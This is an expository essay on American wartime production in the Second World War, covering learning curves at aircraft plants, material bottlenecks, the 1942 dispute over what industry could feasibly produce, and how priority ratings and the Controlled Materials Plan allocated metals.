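Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, tested this idea on wartime aircraft plants. The AAF made every manufacturer report each month on output, hours and shifts. The reports cover 204 production lines, each a combination of plant and model, across 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. Ilzetzki measured labour productivity from the hours that went into the last plane each line delivered in the month, and total factor productivity as output relative to labour and capital combined. The measure of capital was the floor space in production, adjusted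 for how many hours a week the plant ran.

These records show why a simple learning curve is unreliable. Lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive during the previous twelve months. Officials tended to give orders to the plants most likely to deliver, so high productivity partly caused the extra experience.

To get around this, Ilzetzki looked for changes in orders that did not depend on how well a particular plant was doing. Military strategy decided whether the country needed more bombers, fighters or transport planes. If every other bomber line was producing more, a given bomber line was probably getting more orders too, whatever its own efficiency. Ilzetzki used the output of all other lines making the same broad type of plane to predict each line's orders, then compared them with the line's productivity over the following months. The comparison accounts for lasting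 differences between lines and for changes that affected the whole industry at once.

In the final version of the paper, Ilzetzki (2024) finds that a 1 per cent increase in demand raised both output per hour and total factor productivity by about 0.5 per cent a year later. In the 2023 version, the estimated effect was about a third of a per cent.

Output per hour responded most to demand in plants that were short of capacity. A 1 per cent increase in demand raised it by 0.52 per cent in plants that used their capital more intensively than the median at the start of the war, and by 0.28 per cent in plants below the median.

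The result relies heavily on the method for predicting orders. Without it, the link between demand and productivity is only 0.03 per cent and could easily be zero. One plausible reason is that officials steered some orders to areas with spare labour, where plants may have been less productive, which would hide the benefit of extra demand in a simple comparison. But a reader who doubts the prediction method has little reason to accept the size of the effect.

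The strained plants were about twice as old as the less strained ones, but the difference between the two groups remained when Ilzetzki allowed for age. Productivity also did not grow faster at plants whose modification centres, which altered finished planes for the AAF, were taking on more staff. This is evidence against the possibility that plants only seemed more productive because they left more work to those centres.

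Plants that were short of capacity did not improve faster overall. Between January 1943 and January 1945, output per worker grew slightly more at the plants that had started with more slack, although the difference is not statistically significant. A shortage of capacity made a plant respond more strongly to additional orders, but this does not show that shortages are good for productivity in general.

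Before the war, workers built planes largely by hand to each customer's specifications. Under wartime pressure, manufacturers moved to standard parts and assembly lines, often with advice or managers from the car industry. Ilzetzki finds suggestive evidence that heavy demand led to these methods mainly at plants already running near capacity. Those plants also subcontracted more work and were better at keeping absenteeism down when orders rose.

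The timing fits this account. In the typical plant, capital was in use 52 per cent of the time at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 per cent in peacetime. The figure then fell through 1943 while productivity rose quickly. Plants were apparently producing more per hour and could run for fewer hours.

### A low starting point

Wartime costs probably fell so fast partly because they started high. The economic historian Alexander Field has criticised other historians for focusing on the eventual recovery in productivity and ignoring the losses before it. A review on the history website Bunk quotes Field's argument that switching products made industry less productive, and that shortages and hoarding left plants idle at times. Workers who had spent years making cars had learned a lot that was of no use for making tanks.

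A steep learning curve can partly reflect recovery from a disorganized start. Boeing's labor per bomber fell from 71 worker-years to fewer than eight, partly through new efficiency and partly because the company got past the confusion of starting up a greatly enlarged plant with thousands of new workers. Converting a factory to a new product also makes early production less efficient, because some of the factory's existing experience no longer applies. AI systems that could plan the new work well from the first day might avoid some of these losses, but costs would then fall less steeply because there would be fewer early mistakes to correct.

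Large orders did lower costs in the war. Lafond and colleagues and Ilzetzki both find this, and both tried seriously to rule out the possibility that falling costs led to larger orders instead. But the familiar figure of 20 per cent per doubling of cumulative output describes labour hours in industries that were new to mass production, and it includes the effects of better equipment and the passage of time. Across a broad range of weapons, experience alone lowered total cost by roughly 4 to 7 per cent per doubling. A forecaster who applies 20 per cent to the whole cost of a product, and assumes that savings will arrive as fast as factories can turn out units, is expecting larger and faster savings from experience than American industry achieved.

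## What held production back

Experience made each ship cheaper to build, but a yard still couldn't finish a ship without valves. American industry was short of something at almost every stage of the buildup. The input in shortest supply, the bottleneck, limited output however plentiful everything else was.

### One missing part

When a product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, output follows a simple rule:

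output = min(xᵢ / aᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the available quantity of input i, and aᵢ is the quantity each finished unit requires. Input i can support xᵢ/aᵢ units, and output is the smallest of these numbers.

Suppose a cargo ship needs 3,000 tons of steel plate, one turbine and 500 valves. A yard receives 30,000 tons of plate, 8 turbines and 3,000 valves a month.

| | Enough plate for | Enough turbines for | Enough valves for | Ships finished |
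|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 ships | 8 ships | 6 ships | 6 |
| Valve supply doubles | 10 ships | 8 ships | 12 ships | 8 |
| Turbine supply doubles too | 10 ships | 16 ships | 12 ships | 10 |

Doubling the supply of valves raises output by only a third, because the yard then runs out of turbines. If the supply of turbines doubles too, the yard runs out of plate. Before either increase, the yard receives 12,000 tons of plate a month that it cannot use, while other factories may be waiting for steel.

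American shipyards had much the same trouble in the spring of 1942. The economist Mordecai Ezekiel studied them for the WPB's Planning Committee, and his report appears in the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). By October 1941 the yards had received enough steel, by weight, for 55 more ships than they had completed six months later. Much of it came in the wrong sizes or the wrong order, so they had complete sets for considerably fewer ships than the weight alone would suggest. Some yards had plate a month or more before they needed it, while others were waiting for it.

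Turbines and gears were also scarce. Ezekiel expected the shortage to delay about 30 of the 183 faster cargo ships due in 1942 until 1943. The simpler Liberty ships used an older kind of steam engine, and makers of that engine were far enough ahead of schedule to supply about 75 extra ships in 1942. Proportions were therefore not completely fixed, since a country willing to accept slower ships could get around the turbine shortage.

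### From machine tools to workers

American industry faced a series of shortages in roughly this order, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). After France fell in June 1940, the country lacked factories and machine tools. Once new tools were in place, factories could use more metal than the mills could supply. When the metal supply grew, factories ran short of components such as bearings, valves, small electric motors and crankshafts, and those shortages lasted through at least half of 1943. By 1944 labour was the only resource still generally scarce.

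These stages overlapped. Builders had started new turbine and gear plants in early summer 1941, but a year later some were still waiting for the large machine tools they needed to reach full production. But some of the demand for tools was inflated. Manufacturers often would not justify their requests in detail, and when the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics reviewed its contracts carefully, it was able to authorise far fewer new tools.

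Steel plate was the main worry for merchant shipping in 1942. In April the Maritime Commission, which ordered the ships, was due to get 283,000 tons out of an expected total of 855,000. Ezekiel calculated that the Commission would need 390,000 tons a month by December. Part of the solution was to switch mills from rolling thinner strip steel to rolling plate. This took little new equipment, and four mills alone could add 95,000 tons a month.

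The supply still fell short. According to a textbook that Landon-Lane and Rockoff quote, the shipbuilding programme was cut on 4 July for lack of plate, glass, valves, turbines and engines. In August the WPB limited September's plate for merchant ships to 368,800 tons, and the Maritime Commission replied that it could not meet its 1943 goal under that limit. The Planning Committee's executive director, Edward Dickinson, thought 400,000 tons a month would be enough if the yards spread their work more evenly, used up their stocks and reduced their allowance for waste.

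In October 1942 Stacy May, the War Production Board's chief statistician, put the shortage of copper at 26 per cent and of aluminium at 14 per cent. The aluminium figure understated the problem for aircraft makers, who needed rods, forgings and other shapes. Since at least mid-September, capacity to make these shapes had been 20 per cent below capacity to make raw ingots, so more ingots alone would not have produced more planes. A shortage of heavy machines was delaying the new shaping plants.

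Explosives depended on an even longer supply chain. In September 1941 the goal for TNT was 2.8 million pounds a day, but by March 1942 some estimates of the desirable output had reached 10 million. That would take about 250 million gallons of toluene a year, and industry was making it at a rate of 60 million. More than half of the toluene came from oil refineries, which could keep making it only if they could also get rid of their petrol. The ships and tank cars that carried petrol to the eastern states were running short, which threatened the supply of TNT. One consultant suggested pumping the surplus petrol into the ground so that the refineries could keep making toluene.

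Rubber became scarce after Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off most of the natural supply. Synthetic rubber required butadiene, which refineries could make from petroleum. Civilians were using less petrol, which left some refinery equipment spare, and in August 1942 officials proposed converting it to produce butadiene and other war materials. The conversions would use less than 15 per cent of the scarce materials needed for comparable new plants and yield 200,000 tons of butadiene a year.

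Aviation fuel used the same petroleum stocks as butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The rubber and aviation-fuel programmes also competed with the Navy's escort ships for components. After a bitter dispute, the rubber director, William Jeffers, had to accept 43.6 per cent of what he wanted, according to Time's *business struggle for power*.

Workers were still plentiful in early 1942. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the Planning Committee, expected shortages of particular skills and of workers near the new plants well before the country as a whole ran out of labour. He also drafted a report on the critical housing shortage in shipbuilding towns. The committee set the report aside in March to concentrate on the size of the munitions programme.

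Blaisdell's forecast was largely right. In 1944 the War Production Board found many local shortages of workers, but not a national shortage severe enough to reduce total output. Plants that made tyres and cotton duck (a heavy canvas used for tents) could not find enough people. The armed forces released some skilled workers, and the tyre industry moved to a seven-day week. Temporary cuts in orders made the shortages worse, because workers left and plants could not quickly get them back.

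Attempts to relieve one shortage could also create another. Gropman cites the historian Harold Vatter's complaint that locomotive plants switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more. Truck plants took on aircraft work, and trucks later ran short. Another historian, Alan Milward, found that the government had helped build factories that had no prospect of getting enough raw materials.

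Firms that expected shortages made them worse by stockpiling materials. Charles Chambers, who studied inventories for the Planning Committee, reported in September 1942 that inventories had grown faster since 1939 than sales could justify. Government priority ratings obliged suppliers to fill some orders first, so a contractor with a high rating could stockpile materials that another plant needed immediately.

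### The cost of changing designs

Design changes disrupted production well beyond Willow Run. According to the War Production Board, they were the main reason that tanks, planes and aircraft radar were behind schedule in 1944. Flight tests of the B-29 bomber led to 900 changes before large-scale production began. In one extreme case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying a plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

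Refusing changes would also have wasted resources. In September 1942 the Planning Committee complained that factories were still using scarce materials on weapons that combat had shown to be out of date. Some output was therefore lost in order to make better weapons, and a count of finished planes doesn't measure that benefit.

### The feasibility dispute

By early 1942 the armed forces and other agencies were asking for more than American industry could make. Robert Nathan, the economist who chaired the Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, who became its head of research, tried to work out the size of the gap.

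They started from the national income the economy could produce, estimated how much of it could go to war, and checked the result against supplies of materials and labour. With a national income of $105–110 billion in 1942, the country could make about $40 billion of munitions and war construction. With $125 billion in 1943, it could make about $60 billion. Soldiers' pay and food would cost another $7 billion in 1942 and $10 billion in 1943, bringing the war's share of national income to roughly 44 per cent and then 56 per cent.

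Schedules for 1942 had been within these limits in December 1941, but by mid-March they had climbed to $62.6 billion, or about $75 billion with pay and food. Monthly war spending would have had to rise from $2.5 billion at the start of the year to about $10 billion by the end. Nathan attributed the growth in schedules partly to a healthy response to the fighting. He also pointed out that each agency set its own goals and nobody checked whether the country could meet them all.

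| When | Year of programme | Demanded, $ billion | Judged possible, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 1942 | 62.6 | About 40 |
| March 1942 | 1943 | About 110 | About 60 |
| October 1942 | 1943 | 97 | 75 |
| November 1942, after cuts | 1943 | 80.1 | 75 |

In March the committee asked Donald Nelson, head of the WPB, to reduce the goals and stop most contracts for new plants. The goals stayed too high, and Kuznets wrote a longer analysis in August. He wanted military and civilian officials to decide together what the country could make.

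Kuznets and Nathan argued that excessive goals would reduce the number of finished weapons, because factories would use scarce materials on things they could not complete. HistoryNet gives the examples of aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches. Ezekiel had recommended that, if steel ran short, shipyards should postpone whole ships rather than leave several partly built.

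Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, was furious and proposed keeping the analysis from "thoughtful men". At a WPB meeting on 6 October he conceded that the 1942 programme would probably finish about three months late, but objected that cutting the goals would mean recalculating the Army's whole supply programme. Kuznets replied in effect that the Army could keep its totals if it accepted the later dates. Scheduling for a three-month delay would have the same result as a cut and might meet less resistance.

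Planners had some reason to set goals somewhat too high. The WPB later acknowledged that they had deliberately inflated aircraft schedules in 1942 and 1943 to encourage manufacturers and secure enough materials. But the October demands were 29 per cent above the estimated limit, which was more than a modest stretch. If every programme inflates its schedule to secure materials, the extra claims cancel each other out.

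On 13 October the WPB decided to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that their programme was impossible. The military agreed that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production", and both sides accepted a new system for rationing steel, copper and aluminium.

In November the Joint Chiefs cut their 1943 programme from $92.9 billion to $80.1 billion. (The $97 billion in the table also included work left over from 1942.) They took $6.9 billion from the Army's supply programme, including $3.9 billion from the ground forces. They also took $3.7 billion from aircraft and $3 billion from the Navy, while other items rose by $0.8 billion.

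The ground forces were an obvious place to cut because merchant shipping limited how many soldiers could fight abroad. Somervell himself assumed that each soldier needed at least 10 tons of cargo space. President Roosevelt had also given special protection to aircraft, merchant ships, escort ships and aid to Russia. Kuznets welcomed the smaller total but worried that the programmes that were hardest to carry out had changed least. The plan still called for 107,000 planes in 1943, more than American factories made in any year of the war.

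The results for 1942 support the economists. Excluding factories and other construction, the March 1942 goals totaled $47.7 billion, and the reduction proposed in May would have lowered them to $34.4 billion. Industry produced a little over $30 billion of munitions, according to a figure Landon-Lane and Rockoff quote from the journalist Eliot Janeway, so even the reduced goal was slightly too high.

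The economists' forecast for 1943 was less accurate. Munitions alone came to nearly $60 billion that year, the limit they had set in March for munitions and construction together. By October they had raised that limit to $75 billion. Price changes make these comparisons rough, but they were clearly better at seeing that the programme was too large than at predicting how much industry could produce.

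Historians disagree about how much the dispute mattered. Edelstein's *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the decision that followed it as one of the key factors in the eventual size of those forces. Lacey's subtitle credits American economists with winning the war, but a review published by the Hoover Institution, *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, calls this hyperbole. The cuts probably prevented some waste, but cutting an impossible goal does not by itself change output. Any gain depended on whether factories then received better-matched supplies.

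### Testing a programme industry by industry

National totals can show that a programme is too large, but not which industries will fall short. Wassily Leontief, a Harvard economist, had developed a method that could identify those industries. His book *The Structure of American Economy, 1919–1929* (1941) presented input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives the amount of each input it needs per unit, like aᵢ in the bottleneck rule. A planner can then calculate the total output required from every industry:

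x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here d is the list of finished goods the planner wants, A is the table of inputs per unit, x is the total output of each industry, and I is the identity matrix. Ax is what industries use up in supplying each other. The programme is possible only if every industry has the capacity to produce its part of x and there are enough workers to produce all of it.

Suppose the government wants $90 million of weapons from the machinery industry. Each dollar of machinery takes 50 cents of steel, and each dollar of steel takes 20 cents of machinery. The weapons directly require $45 million of steel, but making that steel takes machinery, which takes more steel, so the full requirement is $50 million of steel and $100 million of machinery. If the mills can make only $45 million of steel, the country can produce $81 million of weapons, although a planner who counted only the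 direct use of steel would have approved all $90 million.

The US government adopted the method too late for it to settle the 1942 dispute. During the war, Leontief helped the US Bureau of Labor Statistics build a more detailed table for 1939, which officials used mainly to estimate how the end of war production would affect jobs. After the war, the US Air Force supported work on a larger table for 1947 and used input-output analysis to test whether industry could supply a future mobilisation. Damon Binder has since used such tables to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow.

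An ordinary input-output table assumes that industries cannot substitute one input for another, so it would leave out the option of fitting steam engines instead of turbines. It also usually covers a whole year. Nathan and Blaisdell warned in 1942 that annual figures hid shortages in particular months, because a plant that opened in October could not supply a factory in March.

### What relieved the shortages

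| What helped most | Examples |
|---|---|
| Better planning | Plate in the wrong sizes, hoarded materials, exaggerated requests for machine tools, unnecessary factories |
| More labour | Tyres and cotton duck in 1944 |
| Time and construction | Large machine tools, turbines and gears, aluminium shapes, synthetic rubber, toluene |

Many shortages needed more than one remedy. Planners could get more plate by switching strip mills to making it, but only up to the capacity of the existing mills. Converting refineries saved materials and time, though engineers still had to move and install equipment.

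Poor planning caused much of the production trouble in late 1942. Nathan told the Planning Committee in November that a shortage of materials was not then holding back munitions production, and called for better scheduling. Faster and more accurate planning, by people or by AI systems, could have brought the right parts together sooner. But where a turbine plant was still waiting for its machine tools, better planning could have helped only by getting those tools ordered earlier.

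## How the US government directed production, and how much difference it made

Between 1940 and 1943 American officials tried one system after another for getting scarce materials to the right factories. They could also direct industry more bluntly, by buying weapons, paying for plants and stopping firms from making civilian goods. No single agency held all these powers in practice, not even the War Production Board (WPB).

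### Contracts

In peacetime, a procurement officer advertised a contract, specified the product in detail and usually took the lowest bid. Bokel and Clark's *Acquisition in World War II* traces how Congress and Roosevelt dismantled this system in stages. From 1938 the government could give selected firms "educational orders", contracts that taught them to make complex weapons, without competitive bidding. In March 1940 Congress let the government accept the three lowest bids instead of only the lowest, so that more firms gained experience. A law passed that June let it advance up to 30 per cent of a contract's cost for land, buildings and equipment. After Pearl Harbor, Executive Order 9001 let agencies sign contracts without advertising or taking bids.

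Nobody knew what a new bomber or tank would cost to make, so the usual contract repaid the firm's costs and added a fixed fee. The law capped the fee at 7 per cent, but most firms got 5 per cent and the Army Air Forces generally paid 4, according to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996).

Suppose a firm expects to spend $100 million and agrees to a fee of $5 million. If it actually spends $130 million, the government pays $135 million and the firm still earns $5 million. Some First World War contracts had instead set the fee as a percentage of actual costs, which here would have raised it to $6.5 million. Executive Order 9001 banned that type. A fixed fee gave firms no reason to run up costs and little reason to reduce them.

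Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, formally had authority over all war procurement, but in March and April 1942 he signed orders that left the Army and Navy to design, order and buy their own weapons. A year later, a Senate committee under Harry Truman argued that Nelson might have avoided many of his difficulties by taking over the buying himself. Nelson replied that civilians would have taken too long to learn the work, and that businessmen on his staff would have been buying from their former industries.

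Gropman thinks Nelson may have had no realistic alternative to leaving procurement with the services, because they had always bought their own equipment and would have fought to keep doing so. Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that the WPB also lacked the staff to assess so many contracts. But the decision left the WPB responsible for finding materials without an effective say over how much the services ordered. In the first half of 1942, procurement officers placed about $68 billion of new munitions contracts, more than twice what industry made in the whole year.

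### Government-financed plants

A company that built its own munitions plant risked owning a useless building when the war ended. Tax relief reduced that risk. The Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the government's Reconstruction Finance Corporation, removed most of it by paying for plants, keeping ownership of them and leasing them to private companies to run.

Critics had accused Alcoa, the main American aluminium producer, of expanding too slowly from the late 1930s to 1941. Once the Defense Plant Corporation offered it good profits at little risk, Alcoa began building, and aluminium output tripled between 1941 and 1943. Government loans also let new producers enter the industry. Richard Reynolds used political connections to get a loan and started refining aluminium in competition with Alcoa.

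According to the War Production Board, the armed services themselves operated many of the factories that made guns and ammunition.

A builder also needed steel and machinery, which gave officials a way to stop unnecessary projects. Under the Office of Production Management, the WPB's predecessor, a committee with Army, Navy, labour and civilian-supply members reviewed any project above $50,000 before it could get a priority rating for materials. In April 1942 the WPB banned new plant expansions without its approval, with a large exception for projects that the armed services requested, which received approval automatically. The WPB's Planning Committee warned in March, May and June that the country was building more factories than it could use. New projects fell sharply after the middle of the year, but material shortages and persuasion contributed more to the decline than the formal controls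 did.

### Bans on civilian goods

Limitation orders required a whole industry to cut its output, usually to a percentage of past production. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) gives refrigerators as an example. From August to December 1941, each manufacturer's quota was a percentage of its average sales in the year to June. The percentage depended on the firm's size, and for large firms it was 55 per cent. Other orders only banned the use of a scarce material in a product, such as chrome on cars and baby carriages.

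In February and May 1942, Nelson stopped production of more than 400 civilian products that used iron and steel. Enforcing these bans was simpler than tracing metal through thousands of suppliers. The bans freed machines and workers as well as materials, and gave manufacturers a strong reason to look for war work.

They were hardest on small firms, many of which could not convert and went bankrupt. About 100 large companies received most of the war contracts. Nelson later admitted that small businesses had not received a fair share, but said he lacked the staff to deal with all 184,000 manufacturers in the country.

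Officials also had to decide which civilian goods the war effort could do without. The Army opposed giving materials to makers of farm machinery, and Brehon Somervell, its supply chief, insisted that even coal-mining machinery did not need repair parts. Nelson resisted because munitions production depended on food and coal.

### Priority ratings

Priority ratings determined whose orders suppliers were to fill first. A military officer rated the contract for a finished weapon, the contractor passed the rating on to its subcontractors, and they passed it on to theirs, until it reached the mill or mine.

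Civilian manufacturers who needed a rating applied to Washington. If a firm wanted brass for electrical equipment, for example, its form went to the officials responsible for power equipment, who often consulted the copper and brass branch. A review section then checked that similar activities got similar ratings. At the end of 1941 officials handled several thousand of these forms a day, and by June 1942 as many as 130,000 arrived in a week. To reduce the paperwork, the government gave some essential industries blanket ratings and gave ordinary repairs an automatic low rating.

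The original ratings were A, B and C, each with ten levels. An official who rated a contract A-1 could not be blamed if it was late, so officials gave out more and more A-1 ratings, and contractors added them to their subcontracts. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten new levels, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added AA and AAA. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this "priorities inflation". People at the time came to call a top rating a "hunting license" because it let a firm look for materials but did not guarantee any.

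Ratings failed because they ranked orders without limiting the total. If a mill can make 100 tons of steel and holds three A-1 orders for 60 tons each, it cannot fill them all, and it cannot use the ratings to choose among them. Raising a fourth order to A-1 adds to the shortfall. *Coordinating the War Agencies* compares government agencies that act independently to people who write cheques on the same bank account and soon overdraw it.

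In November 1941, before the United States entered the war, 97.5 per cent of the copper that the government allocated went to orders rated A-1 to A-10. At that rate, all other users would have had 44,000 tons in 1942, compared with the million or so tons that the whole country used in 1940. The A ratings covered weapons, but also many other goods, such as machine tools, farm machinery and health supplies. The Office of Production Management was already admitting that ratings alone could no longer control the flow of some materials.

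Ratings still helped when two urgent programmes needed the same part. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) describes a factory with valve orders from both the escort-ship and synthetic-rubber programmes. Even if each programme has scheduled its valves perfectly, someone has to decide which gets them first. The article also warns that a high rating can make a bad plan worse. If officials schedule too much ammunition, its high rating helps divert metal from products that the armed forces need more.

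### The Production Requirements Plan

The Production Requirements Plan replaced the contractor's judgement about materials with the government's. Some firms joined voluntarily in late 1941, and the War Production Board made the plan compulsory for about 30,000 metal-using plants from the third quarter of 1942.

Every quarter, each plant reported its products, orders and their ratings, stocks, and the materials it expected to need. The WPB added up these requests and compared them with supply. It then told each plant how much of each material it could buy and what rating it could use. Contractors could no longer hand out ratings for materials themselves, and the WPB could avoid giving steel to a plant that lacked the copper to use it.

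The plan was difficult to run because officials in Washington had to make so many decisions. Critics objected that component makers often did not know which weapons their parts would end up in, so they could not fill in the forms properly. If officials lost a form, a plant making a vital part for a bombsight might have to close. The plan also shared out metal according to firms' existing orders, which made it awkward to change the war programme. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite a 1949 history in which David Novick and two colleagues blame the plan's problems on too small a staff, too little time to prepare, and opposition inside the WPB.

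### The Controlled Materials Plan

The WPB announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan (CMP), in November 1942. Its main designer was Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had come from the Army and Navy Munitions Board. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. It rationed steel, copper and aluminium in these steps:

1. Subcontractors worked out how much of each metal they needed per finished unit and reported it to the main contractor.
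2. The main contractor added its own needs and sent the total to the government agency that was buying the product, such as the War Department, the Navy or the Maritime Commission.
3. Each agency sent its total request to the WPB.
4. The WPB compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment for the quarter.
5. The agency adjusted its programme to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
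6. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest down to their subcontractors.
7. A firm ordering metal gave the mill its allotment number, which worked like a ration coupon. The mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the WPB.

Anyone who cheated could face a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. Makers of standard parts who had many customers could get allotments directly from the WPB, because no single agency bought most of what they made.

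Coupons were an important change because they specified a quantity. In the steel mill example, the WPB would issue coupons for about 100 tons instead of letting three agencies claim 180, so each agency had to decide what to give up. Once the WPB had approved a programme, its metal orders ranked equally with all others, and priority ratings no longer affected delivery.

The CMP left more decisions to agencies and contractors than the Production Requirements Plan, which it replaced, though people often describe it as central planning. The earlier plan had covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals. The CMP covered three metals, though officials divided these into more than 50 categories of shapes and alloys. It also let agencies choose among contractors, and contractors choose among subcontractors. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore see it as a retreat from detailed planning.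 Gropman describes it as a way to make the users of metal plan for themselves.

Under the plan, a contractor could receive the right amount of steel and still be waiting for bearings or engines. The U.S. Naval Institute noted that parts made from plentiful materials might be finished long before the parts they had to fit, and that the plan could leave excessive stocks in place unless someone checked them. The WPB therefore still needed separate schedules for components.

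The plan was also slow to start. Eberstadt's files on it are mostly about staffing, because few people with experience controlling materials would move to Washington full time. Nelson, who saw Eberstadt as a possible rival, fired him in February 1943, before the plan began.

Even then, agencies did not always obey it. The office in Dayton, Ohio, that shared out aluminium shapes for aircraft apparently exaggerated its needs to get a bigger allotment. When it received less than it had asked for, it did not cut the aircraft schedule as it should have, which suggests it had never needed the full amount. Its stated needs matched production only after two quarters.

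### Whether the CMP caused the surge

Many historians have credited the CMP with the American production boom. The most influential was the journalist Eliot Janeway, who wrote in 1951 that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". His evidence was that munitions output nearly doubled from 1942 to 1943, the plan's first year in operation. R. Elberton Smith's official history of Army procurement compared the launch of the CMP to D-Day. A 1989 biography of Eberstadt claims that the plan broke the main bottlenecks within little more than a month of November 1942, months before the plan began operating.

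But much of the growth in 1943 came before the Controlled Materials Plan took full effect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that munitions output, on the War Production Board's monthly index, had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Even if the plan caused all the growth after that, it raised monthly output by only about a sixth.

Output per worker followed a similar pattern. It nearly tripled between September 1941 and September 1942, while the old priority system was at its most chaotic, then rose by about a quarter over the following year.

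The metals were also becoming easier to get. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944. Output then fell because customers ordered less, while the mills still had spare capacity.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff's most original evidence is that agencies did not use all their coupons. These are the figures for the last quarter of 1943:

| Metal | Agencies requested | WPB allotted | Agencies passed on to contractors | Supply |
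|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 364 | 331 | 345 |
| Copper alloys (million pounds) | 2,175 | 1,896 | 1,823 | 1,819 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 728 | 686 | 782 |

The agencies requested 27 per cent more carbon steel than was available, then left about 5 per cent of their allotment unused. If steel had been desperately short, they would presumably have used all of it. Smith suggested several explanations, including exaggerated requests, programmes that shrank after the allotments were made, and metal from other sources. Only one of his explanations, that agencies were keeping some of their allotment for emergencies, is consistent with a real shortage.

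This argument is more convincing for aluminium and copper than for carbon steel. Agencies passed on coupons for 12 per cent less aluminium than was available, but for 3 per cent more carbon steel. Other coupons seem to have gone unused further down the chain, which would have reduced the excess for steel, but nobody recorded how many.

The CMP could have helped in ways that the totals do not show. Firms might have changed their behaviour as soon as the WPB announced the plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think this unlikely, because the WPB had little credibility by then and a firm that expected rationing had good reason to hoard. The plan might also have prevented a later collapse in output, but they argue that a working factory with a trained workforce can normally keep going as long as it has orders. This is a reasonable generalization, but they do not test it.

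Landon-Lane and Rockoff also looked for signs that factories used metal or labour more efficiently. At the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of labour rose by about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its peak around the end of the year. The Controlled Materials Plan (CMP) cannot have contributed more than that, and longer production runs probably explain most of the rise. The yards' steel stocks began to fall after May 1943, reached their lowest level in August, then rose again. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the yards were using up steel in a push for maximum output, but the CMP may have played some part, since its trial phase was already under way when the fall began.

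Their regression is less helpful. It relates monthly growth in munitions output, from January 1942 to the peak, to unemployment and to whether the CMP was operating. Estimated growth was 1.2 percentage points a month higher under the plan, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about −5 and +7 points.

The evidence is enough to reject Janeway's claim. The CMP came too late to have caused most of the growth, though it may have reduced waste slightly. This evidence counts much less against government direction in general. The Joint Chiefs had cut their programme in November 1942, after the dispute over what industry could produce, and this probably helped bring demand for metals closer to supply before the CMP took effect. The bans on civilian goods also came early enough to have mattered. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suspect that studies of other wartime controls would reach conclusions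 similar to theirs, but they call this a conjecture.

### The gold-rush comparison

If the CMP did not produce the surge, the prices the government offered may have. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to a gold rush. After the discovery of gold in California in 1848, people went there without being told to, because they saw that the government's fixed price for gold was well above the cost of digging it up. In 1942 the government offered attractive prices for munitions and for the factories to make them, and companies and workers responded in much the same way.

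When DuPont began building a gunpowder plant in southern Indiana, people looking for work increased one town's population from 800 to 15,000. Businessmen also moved quickly into industries that were new to them. Henry Kaiser, for example, used the war to enter shipbuilding, magnesium, steel and aircraft. Across the economy, after-tax company profits rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9 billion in 1942, in 1939 prices.

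But in 1941, when companies were already building many of the most important war plants, profits were slightly lower than in 1939. Higher profits in 1942 cannot have paid for those plants. Companies may have expected good profits later, but they also built because the government was taking most of the risk.

The comparison with a gold rush fits the car industry even less well. A farmer can leave to prospect for gold whether or not other farmers keep ploughing, but carmakers would not give up making cars until the government made their competitors stop too, which no price for tanks could have achieved.

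Historians who emphasise the state give these facts more weight. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) stresses public investment, government-owned plants and the military officials who managed war contracts, and argues that business leaders later played down how much they had relied on them. Paul Koistinen considers the CMP very important, but only one part of a larger system dominated by the military and big business. He also thinks American output was unremarkable given the country's advantages, and that Nelson could have achieved more by standing up to both groups and giving labour and small firms a real voice. Gropman accepts much of the criticism of Nelson but is not persuaded that he could have achieved more in this way.

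Another historian, Robert Cuff, replied to Koistinen that Roosevelt had few options, because business leaders had kept their independence through the Depression and still expected something in return for cooperating. Cuff quoted Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who said that in a capitalist country "you've got to let business make money out of the process".

That remark is compatible with both accounts. Companies came forward because war work paid, and it paid reliably because the government covered their costs and financed their plants. Landon-Lane and Rockoff accept that the state was far more involved in 1942 than in 1849. Their evidence counts against the idea that planners in Washington created the boom by allocating metal, but it does not show that the boom would have happened without the state as customer and investor. Alcoa's slow growth before the Defense Plant Corporation got involved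 suggests that the boom would have been much smaller without the state in those roles.

### Who controlled what

The government had the most control over what industry made for the war. Roosevelt set the broad goals, the armed services chose the weapons, and companies had few other customers once bans on making civilian goods were in force. This control was strong but poorly coordinated, because each service ordered what it wanted and the War Production Board could object only afterwards.

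Control over scarce materials was weaker until 1943. The War Production Board had the legal power to decide who received steel, but under the rating system it did not know how much steel it had promised. The Controlled Materials Plan largely fixed that, but the worst metal shortages were already easing by then.

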